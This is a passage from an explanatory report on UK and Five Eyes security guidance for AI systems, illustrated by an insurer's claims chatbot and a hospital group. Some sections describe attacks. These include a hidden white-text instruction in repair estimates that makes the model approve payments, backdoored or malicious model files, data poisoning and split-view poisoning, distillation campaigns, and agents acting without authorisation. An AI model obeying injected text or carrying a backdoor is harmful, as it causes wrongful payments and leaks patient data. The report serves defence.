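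The guidelines are short, but a later British document shows what similar recommendations could mean for such a company. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology based a voluntary code of practice on the guidelines, according to its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* applies that code to four kinds of organisation, one of which builds a chatbot on an outside company's model. NCSC officials reviewed the guide.

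### Secure design

The agencies want security training to reach more than just developers. Senior leaders should understand the threats, data scientists should keep up with new ones, and users should learn about the risks specific to AI. At the insurer, claims handlers would learn that a repair estimate can contain instructions aimed at the model. Specialists need training too. The NCSC cites research that found many machine-learning practitioners didn't know the weaknesses of their algorithms or lacked the tools to assess them. For small firms, Sotiropoulos suggests coding standards, code reviews and mentoring as a form of training.

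Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how, and what damage would follow. The agencies ask providers to consider harm to users, organisations and wider society, and to include cases where the AI component simply behaves unexpectedly. The NCSC suggests asking what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice, since nobody can rely on the model to report it.

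Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 claims a day, averaging £800, and wrongly recommends payment for 10 of them. A dishonest garage then adds an instruction to approve the claim to its estimates, in white text on a white background that people can't see but the model reads. If the trick spreads and wrong recommendations rise to 50 a day, an insurer that pays automatically loses an extra 40 × £800 = £32,000 a day, or £224,000 in a week, so a monthly check would be too slow. Sotiropoulos recommends including functions that the company doesn't use, such as a model's ability to read images when the chatbot needs only text, because an attacker may try them.

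The longest guideline is about designing for security as well as functionality and performance. Providers should first be confident that the task suits AI. The insurer can use a database instead of a language model to check whether a policy was in force on the day of the accident, and the wording of a PDF can't change the result.

The agencies ask providers to treat the weights of third-party models as untrusted code. Some file formats for saving weights, such as Python's "pickle" format, can hold commands that run when a program loads the file, so an attacker who has tampered with the file may be able to take over the computer. The agencies ask providers to scan imported models and to open them in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which malicious commands can't reach anything valuable.

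These measures don't reveal whether the weights themselves are harmful. The NCSC describes a demonstration in which researchers altered a language model to produce false output, disguised it as a popular model, and uploaded it to a public library. A scan for hidden commands would not catch this, so the provider also needs to know where a model came from. The insurer never loads the AI company's weights, but if it downloads a small model to search its policy documents, it should scan and isolate that model.

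For the insurer, the most important request is to restrict what the AI component can trigger. The agencies' examples include changing files and sending output to other systems, and they suggest adding fail-safes outside the AI component if necessary. The insurer could write in the model's prompt that it must never approve more than £500, but an attacker's text might override that instruction. The NCSC accepts that measures against prompt injection can't eliminate the attack. A more dependable safeguard is ordinary code in the payment system that blocks any payment above £500 until a claims handler approves it.

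In the example, the 40 extra wrong payments would then cost at most £20,000 a day instead of £32,000, if handlers catch the larger ones. This is still a lot, so the insurer might require approval for every payment. Sotiropoulos bases the choice of whether to require approval on the consequences of a mistake. Staff can cancel a wrongly booked appointment, so the chatbot may book one by itself, but a person should approve a personalised offer before a customer sees it. The approval must involve real scrutiny, and Sotiropoulos warns against interfaces that condition people to click a button.

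The same guideline covers information that leaves the system. The agencies suggest that users log in and confirm before the system sends potentially sensitive data to an outside API. Replies should be useful without giving an attacker unnecessary detail. If the assistant showed claimants a fraud score, for instance, a fraudster could resubmit a claim with small changes until the score fell.

The last design guideline is about choosing a model. The agencies list considerations such as its complexity, training data and origin, and how well people can explain its outputs. The NCSC advises starting with simple, easily interpreted techniques where possible. A model that is too large for its dataset may memorise more of the training data and behave unreliably on unfamiliar inputs. The insurer can compare several companies' models on its own claims, but it can't inspect their training data or retrain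 them to resist attack unless the supplier allows it.

### Secure development

The agencies ask providers to hold AI suppliers to the same security standards as other software suppliers, and to keep checking them throughout the system's life. The insurer would ask the AI company how it protects claims data, how long it keeps the data and whether it trains models on them. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a chatbot's developers change supplier because the old one refuses to put such commitments in the contract. A large insurer may have enough choice and bargaining power to do the same, but a small one may have to accept standard terms.

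For critical systems, the provider should also be ready to switch to an alternative if a supplier no longer meets its security criteria. Sotiropoulos suggests a second model supplier, a model run on the company's own computers or, if neither is available, pre-written replies. With a second model, the insurer has more testing to do, because a malicious PDF may work against one model but not the other.

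The guidelines ask providers to know what AI-related assets they have, where these are and how to restore them after an attack. The agencies count prompts, user feedback, logs and security assessments as assets, along with models and data. An assessment that lists the assistant's known failures would help an attacker. The logs would too, and the agencies want providers to treat them as sensitive. They also ask providers to protect AI-generated content according to the sensitivity of what went into it, so the assistant's summary of a medical report needs the same protection as the report.

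The documentation guideline covers data, models and prompts, including the standing instructions a provider gives a model. Providers should record where training data came from, what the system is for, its limits and likely failures, and when to review it. The insurer depends on the AI company for information about the model's training, but it can record its own prompts, the model version behind each recommendation, and every change to either. Then, if wrong payments begin on 3 March, investigators can see what changed on 2 March. Sotiropoulos also suggests an alert whenever somebody edits a prompt that contains safeguards.

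The agencies expect technical debt, the extra work that earlier shortcuts create, to be high in AI because products change quickly and the field has few settled protocols. They ask providers to track and manage this debt from the start, not to avoid it altogether. At the insurer, one such shortcut might be a prompt full of workarounds for one company's model, which would make changing suppliers slow and risky.

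This guideline is also the only one that mentions decommissioning, in a single clause. The NCSC devotes a separate part of its principles to the end of life, because a discarded model can still reveal information about its training data. It also advises organisations to consider how long they may need to explain decisions based on a model. An insurance customer might dispute a rejected claim years later, after the AI company has withdrawn the model that assessed it. The insurer could no longer rerun the claim and would have to rely on its own records.

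### Secure deployment

Infrastructure security covers the computers, networks and accounts around the model. The agencies ask for access controls on APIs, models and data, both during research and after release. They also ask for separate environments for sensitive code or data. The insurer would protect the secret key that gives its software access to the AI company's API. It could follow Sotiropoulos and use separate API connections for development and live service, and invented data for development and testing. A developer's mistake would then be less likely to expose a real customer's claim.

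The guideline on protecting the model deals with theft and tampering. Attackers may copy the weights directly, or send a model many questions and use the answers to build an imitation or reconstruct training data. The agencies ask for ordinary security measures around the model and controls on the interface used to query it. For very sensitive data, they mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. They admit that strong mathematical guarantees can be difficult or expensive to apply.

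The same guideline asks providers to publish hashes or digital signatures of model files and datasets. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a buyer can detect tampering. However, an intruder who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash next to it. Sotiropoulos recommends that developers of openly available models publish the hash in several places, including their own website. A digital signature gives stronger protection as long as the developer keeps the secret key safe, because an intruder can't make a valid signature without it.

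A valid hash doesn't show that a model is harmless. If an attacker poisoned the data before training, the developer would compute a correct hash of a poisoned model. Hashes also don't help a customer who never receives the model file. Sotiropoulos marks them "not applicable" for the chatbot company. The insurer doesn't receive the file either, so it can't use a hash to check which model is answering its requests.

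Under the guideline on incidents, providers should assume that some attacks will succeed. They should plan for different scenarios, keep offline backups of critical resources and train staff to handle incidents that involve AI. When the insurer discovers the white-text trick, it should be able to stop automatic payments within minutes while handlers keep processing claims by hand. If it has never rehearsed this, it may find that nobody on duty at the weekend has the authority to stop the payments.

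The agencies want customers and users to receive high-quality audit logs at no extra charge. The insurer would benefit as a customer, because it may need the AI company's logs to find out whether an intruder used its API key. If the insurer licensed the assistant to insurance brokers, the agencies would want it to give them logs too. But the agencies don't define "high-quality" or say how long logs should be kept.

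Deciding what to log is difficult. Sotiropoulos advises chatbot operators to record details such as the time and session number, but to avoid storing full prompts and replies unless they are anonymous or necessary for troubleshooting. This protects customers' privacy, but an investigator couldn't find the malicious sentence in a log that contains only those details. The insurer can partly solve this by linking each log entry to the original PDF, which it keeps in the claims file under stricter access controls.

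Providers should put models, applications and systems through "appropriate and effective" security evaluation before release. The agencies name benchmarking, which compares results on a fixed set of tests, and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Sotiropoulos recommends hiring outside testers with relevant skills and testing a chatbot for prompt injection through uploaded PDFs.

Suppose the insurer's testers prepare 200 malicious estimates and none of them fools the assistant. If real attacks were drawn at random from the same kinds of estimate, the insurer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200) of them would succeed. But attackers have reason to look for wording that nobody has tested, so the true risk could be much higher. Good test results therefore support releasing the assistant with limits on its actions, but not removing those limits.

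Under the last deployment guideline, providers should make it easy for users to use the system safely. Ideally, the most secure setting is the only one. If users need a choice, the default should be secure. Providers should also tell users which parts of security they are responsible for and where their data may go. At the insurer, for example, a claims handler shouldn't be able to switch off the £500 limit to clear a backlog. Claimants should be told that an outside company's model will process their documents, and whether people at that company may read them.

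### Secure operation and maintenance

The agencies want providers to measure a system's outputs and performance after release so that they can notice sudden and gradual changes that affect security, and identify possible intrusions as well as natural data drift. For example, the insurer would approve more claims than usual after a hailstorm even without an attack, but a rise confined to estimates from three garages would be more suspicious.

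The insurer could ask handlers to check 100 random recommendations a day. They would find about one wrong payment a day at the normal error rate and about five during the white-text attack. One day's count could be misleading, but over a week of the attack they would find about 35 errors instead of seven. Some providers can also monitor the model's internal calculations for signs of trouble. Sotiropoulos doesn't propose this for the chatbot company because someone else operates its model.

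Providers should also monitor and log inputs, within the limits of privacy law, so that they can investigate misuse. The agencies suggest looking for inputs that are adversarial or very different from the training data. The insurer doesn't have the training data, but it can compare new estimates with past ones, and its software can flag text in a PDF that is invisible on the page. The NCSC adds that many attacks involve repeated queries, often much faster than a normal user's. Limiting the number of queries slows these attacks, but it won't stop a garage that needs only one estimate to succeed.

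In the guideline on updates, the agencies ask providers to include automated updates by default in every product and to treat major updates like new versions. The NCSC explains that a retrained model may give quite different results, particularly on cases that the old one could barely handle. A change to the prompt can also alter the system's behaviour. The insurer should therefore rerun all 200 malicious estimates, along with a set of ordinary claims, when the AI company replaces its model. The agencies don't define "major", so the insurer must decide whether one new sentence in its prompt requires the full test.

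Automatic updates and careful testing can conflict. Customers want software flaws fixed at once, but a sudden change of model could undo safeguards that worked with the old one. The agencies suggest preview access and versioned APIs, which let customers try the new model while they continue to use the old one. Sotiropoulos recommends at least a month's notice of model updates and at least a month to test them.

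Finally, the agencies ask providers to share what they learn by joining groups that exchange security information, letting researchers look for and report flaws, and publishing bulletins when needed. The insurer could warn its competitors about the white-text trick, since the same garages probably send them estimates too. It should be more careful about sharing details of its own defences, and the NCSC advises organisations to review such material before publishing it.

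### Which guidelines matter most to the insurer

The insurer cannot inspect or repair the model it depends on, so the guidelines that matter most to it are those on choosing a reliable supplier, limiting the model's actions, testing the assistant, monitoring its results and retesting it after a change. The guidance on protecting the model barely applies, because the insurer has no weights to steal or hash. It only needs to stop people from using the assistant to probe the AI company's model. Protecting the model would be one of the AI company's highest priorities.

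The agencies don't say what would prove that a provider has followed a guideline. The table suggests evidence the insurer could show a customer or auditor, and indicates how much each guideline matters in this example.

| Guideline | Importance to the insurer | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Design** | | |
| Raise staff awareness of threats and risks | Medium | Results of an exercise in which staff look for doctored estimates |
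| Model the threats to your system | Medium | A dated threat model and the design changes that followed |
| Design your system for security as well as functionality and performance | High | A test in which the payment system refuses a forbidden payment that the model recommends |
| Consider security benefits and trade-offs when selecting your AI model | Medium | A written comparison of several models on the same claims |
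| **Development** | | |
| Secure your supply chain | High | The supplier's contract and the record of a trial switch to the backup |
| Identify, track and protect your assets | Medium | An inventory and a successful restoration from backup |
| Document your data, models and prompts | Medium | The prompt and model version behind any past claim that the auditor picks |
| Manage your technical debt | Low | A list of shortcuts, each with an owner and a repair date |
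| **Deployment** | | |
| Secure your infrastructure | Medium | Access records and the report of a test break-in |
| Protect your model continuously | Low | Query limits, and hashes of any model files the insurer shares |
| Develop incident management procedures | Medium | The report of a rehearsal, with the time it took to stop payments |
| Release AI responsibly | High | A test report from before the release, including failures and repairs |
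| Make it easy for users to do the right things | Medium | The settings of a newly created account |
| **Operation and maintenance** | | |
| Monitor your system's behaviour | High | Weekly error counts and the action taken after each alert |
| Monitor your system's inputs | Medium | Logs from which an investigator can reconstruct a staged attack |
| Follow a secure by design approach to updates | High | Test results for each version of the model and prompt |
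| Collect and share lessons learned | Low | A public address for reporting flaws, and the dates of reports and fixes |

A staged attack or a restored backup is much stronger evidence than a policy document or a training register, because it shows whether the protection worked on that day. A policy document shows only that somebody wrote a policy, and a training register shows who attended.

### Guidelines without a pass mark

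The agencies phrase most of the guidelines as present-tense statements about the reader, such as "You apply good infrastructure security principles", so they describe an organisation that already follows them. The guidelines set no thresholds, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks or a deadline for fixing a flaw, and include no test of compliance.

The guidelines also set no levels for systems that need more protection. The UK NCSC and its partners say providers should treat AI security risks as critical when a break-in could, for example, leak confidential data or seriously disrupt a business. This would apply to the insurer's assistant, but the agencies ask for no additional measures in such cases.

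Statements about results suit guidelines that cover every type of machine learning, because a fixed limit on errors that is reasonable for a spam filter could be dangerously loose for a hospital. They also stay useful longer than instructions to use a particular tool, which matters because models and attacks change quickly.

The disadvantage is that very different efforts can count as following the same guideline. One insurer might test its assistant with 20 malicious PDFs in an afternoon, while another hires specialists for a month. Each could claim to have evaluated its assistant appropriately, and a customer couldn't tell from the claim which assistant was safer. The guideline on release also doesn't require the system to pass. Read literally, it would let a provider release an assistant that did badly in the tests, as long as the evaluation was effective and the provider told users about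 the known limitations.

The guidelines' use of the present tense also obscures which requests are essential. The British code of practice separates what organisations "shall" do from what they "should" do, and Sotiropoulos's guide adds examples with figures, such as repairing critical flaws in outside software components within 48 hours and moderate ones within 14 days. The figures are only illustrations, and the guide leaves it to standards bodies and the assurance industry to determine how to verify that an organisation has met the code. The NCSC's own principles don't provide a way to verify this either, because the NCSC states that they are neither a checklist nor a complete framework for grading a system.

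More detail would also make the guidelines harder for some companies to follow. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK government AI security guidance* describes the British guide's example controls as a helpful start that will need expansion once organisations have tried them and measured their effect. It adds that smaller companies may find the controls difficult, especially start-ups that sell AI tools to clients. A start-up with three engineers might be able to follow the general statement about fixing problems quickly but fail to meet a 48-hour deadline.

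An auditor could still check some of the 2023 requests with a yes or no, such as whether a provider charges extra for audit logs or publishes a hash for a model file. These are easy to check because they concern visible actions, but a poisoned model can have both a correct hash and free logs. The more important question is whether the insurer has restricted its assistant enough, and an auditor would need to know the insurer's claims, payment system and likely attackers to answer it.

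## What the 2024 guidance asks of organisations that run AI systems

The 2023 guidelines are mainly for organisations that offer AI systems under their own name. An organisation that installs somebody else's system can't change how the developer trained the model, but it controls the computers, accounts and networks around the model. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is an 11-page guide for these organisations, written with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of the other Five Eyes countries. It expands on the deployment and operation stages of the 2023 guidelines.

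### Whom the guidance covers

The agencies consider their advice most applicable to organisations that run an externally developed AI system on premises (on their own computers) or in a private cloud (one that serves a single organisation). They aim it particularly at high-threat, high-value settings, such as those of the defence companies and owners of national security systems that NSA (2024) named as the intended readers.

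The advice does not apply to organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. NCSC-NZ's *Deploying artificial intelligence (AI) systems securely* (2024) repeats this exclusion for customers of AI services run by outside providers. A law firm whose staff use a chatbot in a web browser is therefore not covered. The insurer in the earlier example is a borderline case because it operates its own claims assistant but the model runs on an AI company's computers. It could use the advice on accounts and logs, but not on storing weights.

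The guidance probably leaves out most AI use, though the agencies don't estimate how much. Running a large model takes expensive processors and specialist staff, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable models only as services. But the group the guidance covers seems to be growing. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) reports that organisations are adopting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for lower costs, data privacy and greater control. Maor adds that many of these organisations are not addressing the risks.

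### Advice for customers of AI services

Customers of AI services can turn to *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, the January 2024 document from ASD's ACSC and agencies in ten other countries. One of these, Sweden, had not signed the 2023 guidelines. The document describes the main threats and then puts 12 questions to the reader, several of which a customer can pass on to a supplier before signing a contract:

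- Will the supplier use our inputs to retrain its model, and is there a private version that avoids this?
- In which countries will it store our data?
- What happens to the data when the contract ends?
- How much downtime does the supplier allow itself, and who does what after an incident?

The agencies also cover mistakes that involve no attacker. They give the example of a lawyer who submitted a brief containing at least six invented cases to a New York court and attributed the cases to research with ChatGPT. Staff should therefore learn how far they can rely on a system's output as well as what they may type into it.

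The document doesn't say which answers should stop a purchase. The online version now opens with four simpler instructions: get approval before entering sensitive information into AI tools, check results, learn how the tools use and store data, and follow the organisation's policies. Australia and New Zealand have published separate advice for small businesses that use AI, according to CADE's *Australia and New Zealand issue guidance on artificial intelligence and cyber security*.

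### Securing the deployment environment

Suppose a group of five hospitals downloads an open-weight language model and runs it on its own servers so that patients' notes never leave its network. The model drafts discharge summaries from the notes, and a doctor checks each draft. NSA and its partners wrote the 2024 guidance for this kind of deployment.

The 2024 guidance begins with governance. The person accountable for an organisation's cybersecurity should also be accountable for the security of its AI. If a research department sets up a model, it should confirm with the IT department that the servers meet the organisation's standards. Otherwise, each department might assume that the other installs the security updates. The organisation should also document the threats, the possible damage and the risks it accepts. The agencies also tell organisations to require a threat model from the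 developer, but a hospital using a free model has little leverage to demand one.

The group then has to decide where the AI system ends and the rest of the network begins, and guard the connections between them. The agencies suggest running the model in a locked-down container or virtual machine, which separates it from other programs on the same computer. They also recommend firewalls with allow lists, which block every connection the administrators haven't listed. The hospital's list could have a single entry that lets the patient record system send requests to the model server. If the server can't open outgoing connections, malicious code hidden in the model has no direct way to send patients' notes to an attacker.

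Other measures in this part include updates for hardware such as graphics processors, encryption of weights, outputs and logs, and multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. A physical security key resists phishing because it works only with the genuine site, whereas a fake login page can capture a code sent by text message and pass it on.

### Zero trust

The agencies describe zero trust as a mindset that "assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred". Under zero trust, the system checks each request, grants only the access that the task needs, and monitors activity afterwards. Many organisations protect the edge of their network and trust whatever is inside, but zero trust gives no user, device or program access merely for being inside.

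For example, an attacker might take over a hospital's front-desk computer after a receptionist opens a malicious attachment. If the network trusts every computer inside it, the attacker could reach the model server and the logs, which contain patients' details. With zero trust, the server refuses the connection because it accepts requests only from the record system, and the security team receives an alert that a front-desk computer tried to connect. An attacker who took over a doctor's computer could still read the notes of that doctor's patients, so zero trust limits the damage but doesn't prevent every theft.

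The agencies also want organisations to be able to block a suspicious user immediately, or to cut all incoming connections to the model in a major incident. The hospital can easily disconnect its model because doctors can write summaries themselves for a few days. If a model sorted scans by urgency, disconnecting it could delay treatment, and the hospital would need a tested manual procedure first.

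### Protecting the system continuously

In the second part of the guidance, the agencies first ask deployers to verify each file's origin and integrity, keep an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof archive, and store the keys elsewhere. They also ask deployers to keep code, settings, models and tests in a version control system, which records who changed what. If an update makes the summaries worse, the hospital can then go back to the last version that worked. The agencies suggest automating this rollback.

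The agencies write, "Do not run models right away in the enterprise environment." A hospital, for example, should first open a downloaded model in a secure development zone, a separate set of machines without patient data, and scan it for malicious code.

The March 2026 supply chain guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners explains that scans can miss a lot. It cites 2025 research in which security checks on popular sharing platforms failed to flag malicious model files. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among a model's weights, which antivirus software may not scan. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input includes the attacker's trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

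The same agencies recommend file formats that can hold weights but no executable code, and say these rarely have significant downsides. These formats don't protect against a backdoor in the weights, but they are probably the hospital's best protection against malicious code in a model file, because they don't depend on a scanner recognising the attack.

The hospital also cannot rule out a backdoor by studying how the developer trained the model. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* reported that CISA's July 2026 guidance for US federal agencies advised treating "open source" AI differently from other open-source software, because the licences don't require enough transparency to judge whether a model is trustworthy. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) adds that a developer can publish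 a model under an open-source licence and keep the training data private. Æva Black, who used to lead CISA's work on open-source software, singled out its advice on the risks of running unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks, which include hospital networks.

If the system has an API, the agencies want it to authenticate callers and to check and clean all input, partly to reduce prompt injection. They also want deployers to log inputs, outputs, errors and "intermediate states", a term the agencies don't define, and to watch for unauthorised changes to the model's settings.

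### The strictest measures, for model weights

The NSA and its partners single out a model's weights because the weights embody the computing power, data and technical improvements that went into training it. The document's strictest measures are meant to stop people from stealing the weights.

Two-person control means nobody can reach the weights alone. For example, one administrator requests a copy and another has to approve it. This guards against a dishonest employee and against an outsider who has stolen one administrator's account, but it fails if the second person approves every request without checking it. It can also be expensive, because keeping two authorised people on duty at all hours takes 336 staff hours a week (2 × 168), or about nine full-time jobs of 37.5 hours, before holidays and sickness. An approver on call from home would cost much less.

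A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores encryption keys and uses them without revealing them. If an organisation encrypts its model weights and keeps the key in such a module, a thief who takes a disk or a backup cannot read them. However, the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to copy them from its memory. The agencies also mention these modules for storing the weights themselves, which is unrealistic for large models because 70 billion weights of two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, and manufacturers design the modules for keys of a few kilobytes at most.

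Storing model weights in isolation protects them from attackers who break into an ordinary office computer and then move through the network. The agencies suggest keeping the weights in a protected vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network. Where feasible, they also suggest switching off communication hardware that the storage doesn't need and guarding against side channels, which reveal secrets through physical traces such as power use or electromagnetic signals. Protection against side channels makes more sense for a military contractor than for most businesses.

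As in the 2023 guidelines, the agencies want to limit what a model's answers reveal, so they advise that APIs return only the data the task requires. Suppose the toy spam filter from earlier showed its exact score for every email. An attacker could send an email containing only the word "lottery", see a score of 3, and know that word's weight. A thousand emails, each containing a different word, would reveal a thousand weights. If the filter answered only "junk" or "genuine", the "lottery" email would show only that the weight is above 2, and the attacker would need many more emails to find the exact number. The agencies' stated aim is to hinder model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to learn about its training data.

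Returning less data does less to protect language models, because their ordinary replies are enough to train an imitation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports that six Chinese companies used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models. The companies spread the requests over several cloud providers and used proxies to hide their origin, so a limit on each account would not have been enough. The agencies recommend looking for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, and sharing information between AI companies and cloud providers.

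### Operating the system

The third part covers daily operation. The agencies ask for role-based access control, which might let every doctor use the summariser, or preferably attribute-based access control, which can also restrict access by ward, device and time of day. Administrators should work from separate, specially protected computers, so that a malicious email in their normal inbox can't give an attacker control of the model.

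Before release, outside experts should audit the system and try to break into it, since the staff who built it may overlook their own mistakes. After release, the organisation should watch for data drift and repetitive inputs.

When a deployer changes to a new version of the model, the agencies want a full evaluation to show that accuracy, performance and security are "within acceptable limits". They let the deployer set those limits, but a single overall figure could mislead it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patient records. In 500 test summaries, the old version made 42 errors, two of which were omitted drug allergies, and the new version made 31, six of which were omitted allergies. The new version is better overall but may be more dangerous. The difference in omitted allergies could be due to chance, so the hospital should test more summaries that involve allergies before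 it decides whether to switch.

The agencies also ask for backups that nobody can alter, especially of logs, because intruders often try to erase evidence of what they did. They also want organisations to delete models, keys and other components irretrievably at the end of any process that exposes them. The two requests can conflict, for example if a hospital must erase a patient's details from an unalterable log. One solution is to encrypt each month's logs with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends, which leaves the backup unchanged but unreadable.

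### What the hospital should do first

The guidance ends with a list of particularly important measures, but doesn't rank them by cost or specify which to take first. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026), which covers networks in general, does set priorities. It puts a network inventory, multi-factor authentication and security updates first, and builds towards zero trust practices such as dividing up the network and monitoring it continuously.

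Recent attacks support this order of priorities. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the NCSC on incidents in which AI agents exploited only familiar weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing services. A hospital, for example, would do better to update its web servers before buying a vault for its model weights.

The costs in the table are rough judgements for the hospital group, which already has an IT department.

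| Order | Step | Cost | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name one accountable person and list the servers, software and accounts involved | Low | Nobody overlooks a machine or an update |
| 2 | Download a weights-only file from the developer, check its hash and try it on an isolated machine | Low | Keeps out malicious code and altered files |
| 3 | Install updates, require security keys and restrict connections to the model server | Low to medium | Makes break-ins harder and limits their reach |
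| 4 | Set up protected logs, alerts, an emergency disconnection and a rollback, and rehearse them | Medium | Shortens an incident |
| 5 | Hire outside testers before doctors start to use the system | High | Finds mistakes that staff have missed |
| 6 | Extend zero trust to the whole hospital network | Very high | Protects much more than the AI system |

The group could complete the first three steps before the model receives any patient notes. The sixth step may take years, and the hospital would have good reason to do it even without AI.

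The table leaves out the vault, the hardware security module and the protection against side channels. These measures would keep the weights secret, but anyone can download the same weights from the developer, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing them from the hospital. NSA and its partners don't distinguish between secret and published weights, but they say in general terms that deployers should adapt the measures to their own circumstances, which allows the hospital to skip these three.

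The hospital still has to prevent tampering. An intruder who replaced the file of model weights could make the model leave out allergies, so the server should check the file's hash whenever it loads the weights. Requiring two people to approve a new version is also worthwhile, and takes little work if the group changes models only a few times a year.

If the hospital trains the model further on its own patients' notes, it again has a reason to keep the weights secret, because they are no longer public and may contain traces of the notes. ASD's ACSC describes how researchers in 2023 got ChatGPT to reveal memorised training data, including personal information, by asking it to repeat a word forever. The hospital should encrypt and isolate the weights. It should also restrict who can query the model, because securing the weights doesn't stop the model from revealing notes in its answers.

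### Later additions

The agencies don't appear to have revised the 2024 guidance. NCSC-NZ was still offering the April 2024 text in 2026, and the supply chain guidance published in March 2026 lists it as further reading. When the 2024 guidance was released, NSA promised a series on other subjects, including data security, model testing, incident response and recovery. The data security guidance followed in May 2025.

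NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers part of the promised work on incidents. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. They address cases where an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The 2024 guidance, which is about attackers and doesn't mention agents, has no advice for these cases.

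## What the 2025 guidance asks for the protection of AI data

A machine-learning model gets its rules from data, so an attacker who can change the data can change what the model does. The spammer in the earlier example changed the filter's weights just by clicking "not junk". *AI Data Security* (2025), a 22-page document by the NSA's AI centre and its partners, is based on this risk.

NSA (2025) announced the guidance on 22 May 2025. Most of its intended readers use AI rather than build it, but much of the advice is about collecting data and training models. The hospital group from the previous section could follow this advice when it trains its model further on patients' notes. For the text that the original developer used, it would have to rely on the developer's assurances.

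### Integrity, provenance and trustworthiness

The agencies take their definition of data integrity from a US intelligence glossary. That definition covers how far people can trust data because of its origin and history, and whether anyone has unexpectedly changed it in transit. It combines several properties that need different evidence, so this report separates them. Data has integrity, in the narrower sense used here, if nobody has altered it without permission. Its provenance is where it came from and what has happened to it since. Data is trustworthy if it is accurate enough for its purpose and contains nothing malicious.

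Suppose the hospital group buys 50,000 sample discharge summaries from a data company. Before the company signs the collection, one of its employees maliciously adds 300 summaries that leave out penicillin allergies. The signature is valid and the provenance record correctly names the company, but a model trained on the summaries may learn to omit allergies. Like the correct hash of a poisoned model, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the data since it was signed, not that the data was clean to begin with.

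### The ten general practices

The agencies first recommend using authoritative sources where possible and logging the path that data takes through an AI system. They want this log to be a signed, append-only database, meaning people can add entries but not change or remove old ones. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. Anyone who rewrites an old entry must then recompute all the later ones, and comparing the latest hash with a copy kept elsewhere will reveal the change.

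The next two practices are to check data with hashes during storage and transport, and to sign the original data and every revision. Whoever makes a revision should sign it, so that investigators can trace a bad change to an account. The agencies ask for signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a scheme for protecting a whole dataset with a single hash. It hashes each record together with its label, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. Changing one label changes that final hash, and the program that trains the model won't start if the hash doesn't match. In a dataset of a million records, checking one record against the final hash takes only about 20 further hashes.

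Five practices concern the places where data is stored and processed:

- **Trusted infrastructure:** The agencies recommend zero trust and secure enclaves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* explains that an enclave is an isolated area of a processor, which protects sensitive operations from the rest of the computer.
- **Classification and access control:** Organisations should sort data by sensitivity, and generally give an AI system's output the same classification as its input.
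- **Encryption:** This should cover data in storage, in transit and during processing.
- **Secure storage:** Storage devices should meet a US government standard for encryption hardware and software.
- **Secure deletion:** Organisations should erase drives irretrievably before they reuse or discard them.

The practice on privacy includes data masking, which replaces real names and other sensitive details with realistic inventions. It also includes differential privacy, the technique of adding random noise that the 2023 guidelines mention for very sensitive data. The agencies refer readers elsewhere for the mathematics. In its basic form, a randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

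Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε is the "privacy budget". If ε is 0.1, including a patient's record can make any result at most about 1.11 (e^0.1) times as likely, so the result reveals very little about whether the patient is in the data. If ε is 5, the factor is about 148 and the guarantee is weak.

The agencies warn that this protection reduces accuracy. One standard method for publishing a count of patients adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published count would typically be off by about ten patients. An error of that size hardly matters for a count of 2,000 but makes a count of six useless.

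In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Suppose each of the five hospitals trains a copy on its own notes and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them. If the hospitals' changes to one weight are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the shared weight rises by 0.2. If an attacker at the last hospital sends 10.2 instead, the shared weight rises by 2.2, and the server can't check that hospital's notes to find out why. Federated learning therefore protects privacy but can make poisoning harder to investigate. The server could reject extreme changes, but a careful attacker would send smaller ones.

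The tenth practice is to repeat the risk assessment as threats change. NSA and its partners also want organisations to retest a model whenever they add new data or user feedback, and to protect the feedback as carefully as the original training data.

### Datasets made of web links

The agencies devote the longest part of the document to the data supply chain and base much of it on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Many large image datasets are lists of web links with captions, because distributing the images would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user therefore downloads the images again. Some of the websites' domain names expire, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the curator and the later user see different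 content.

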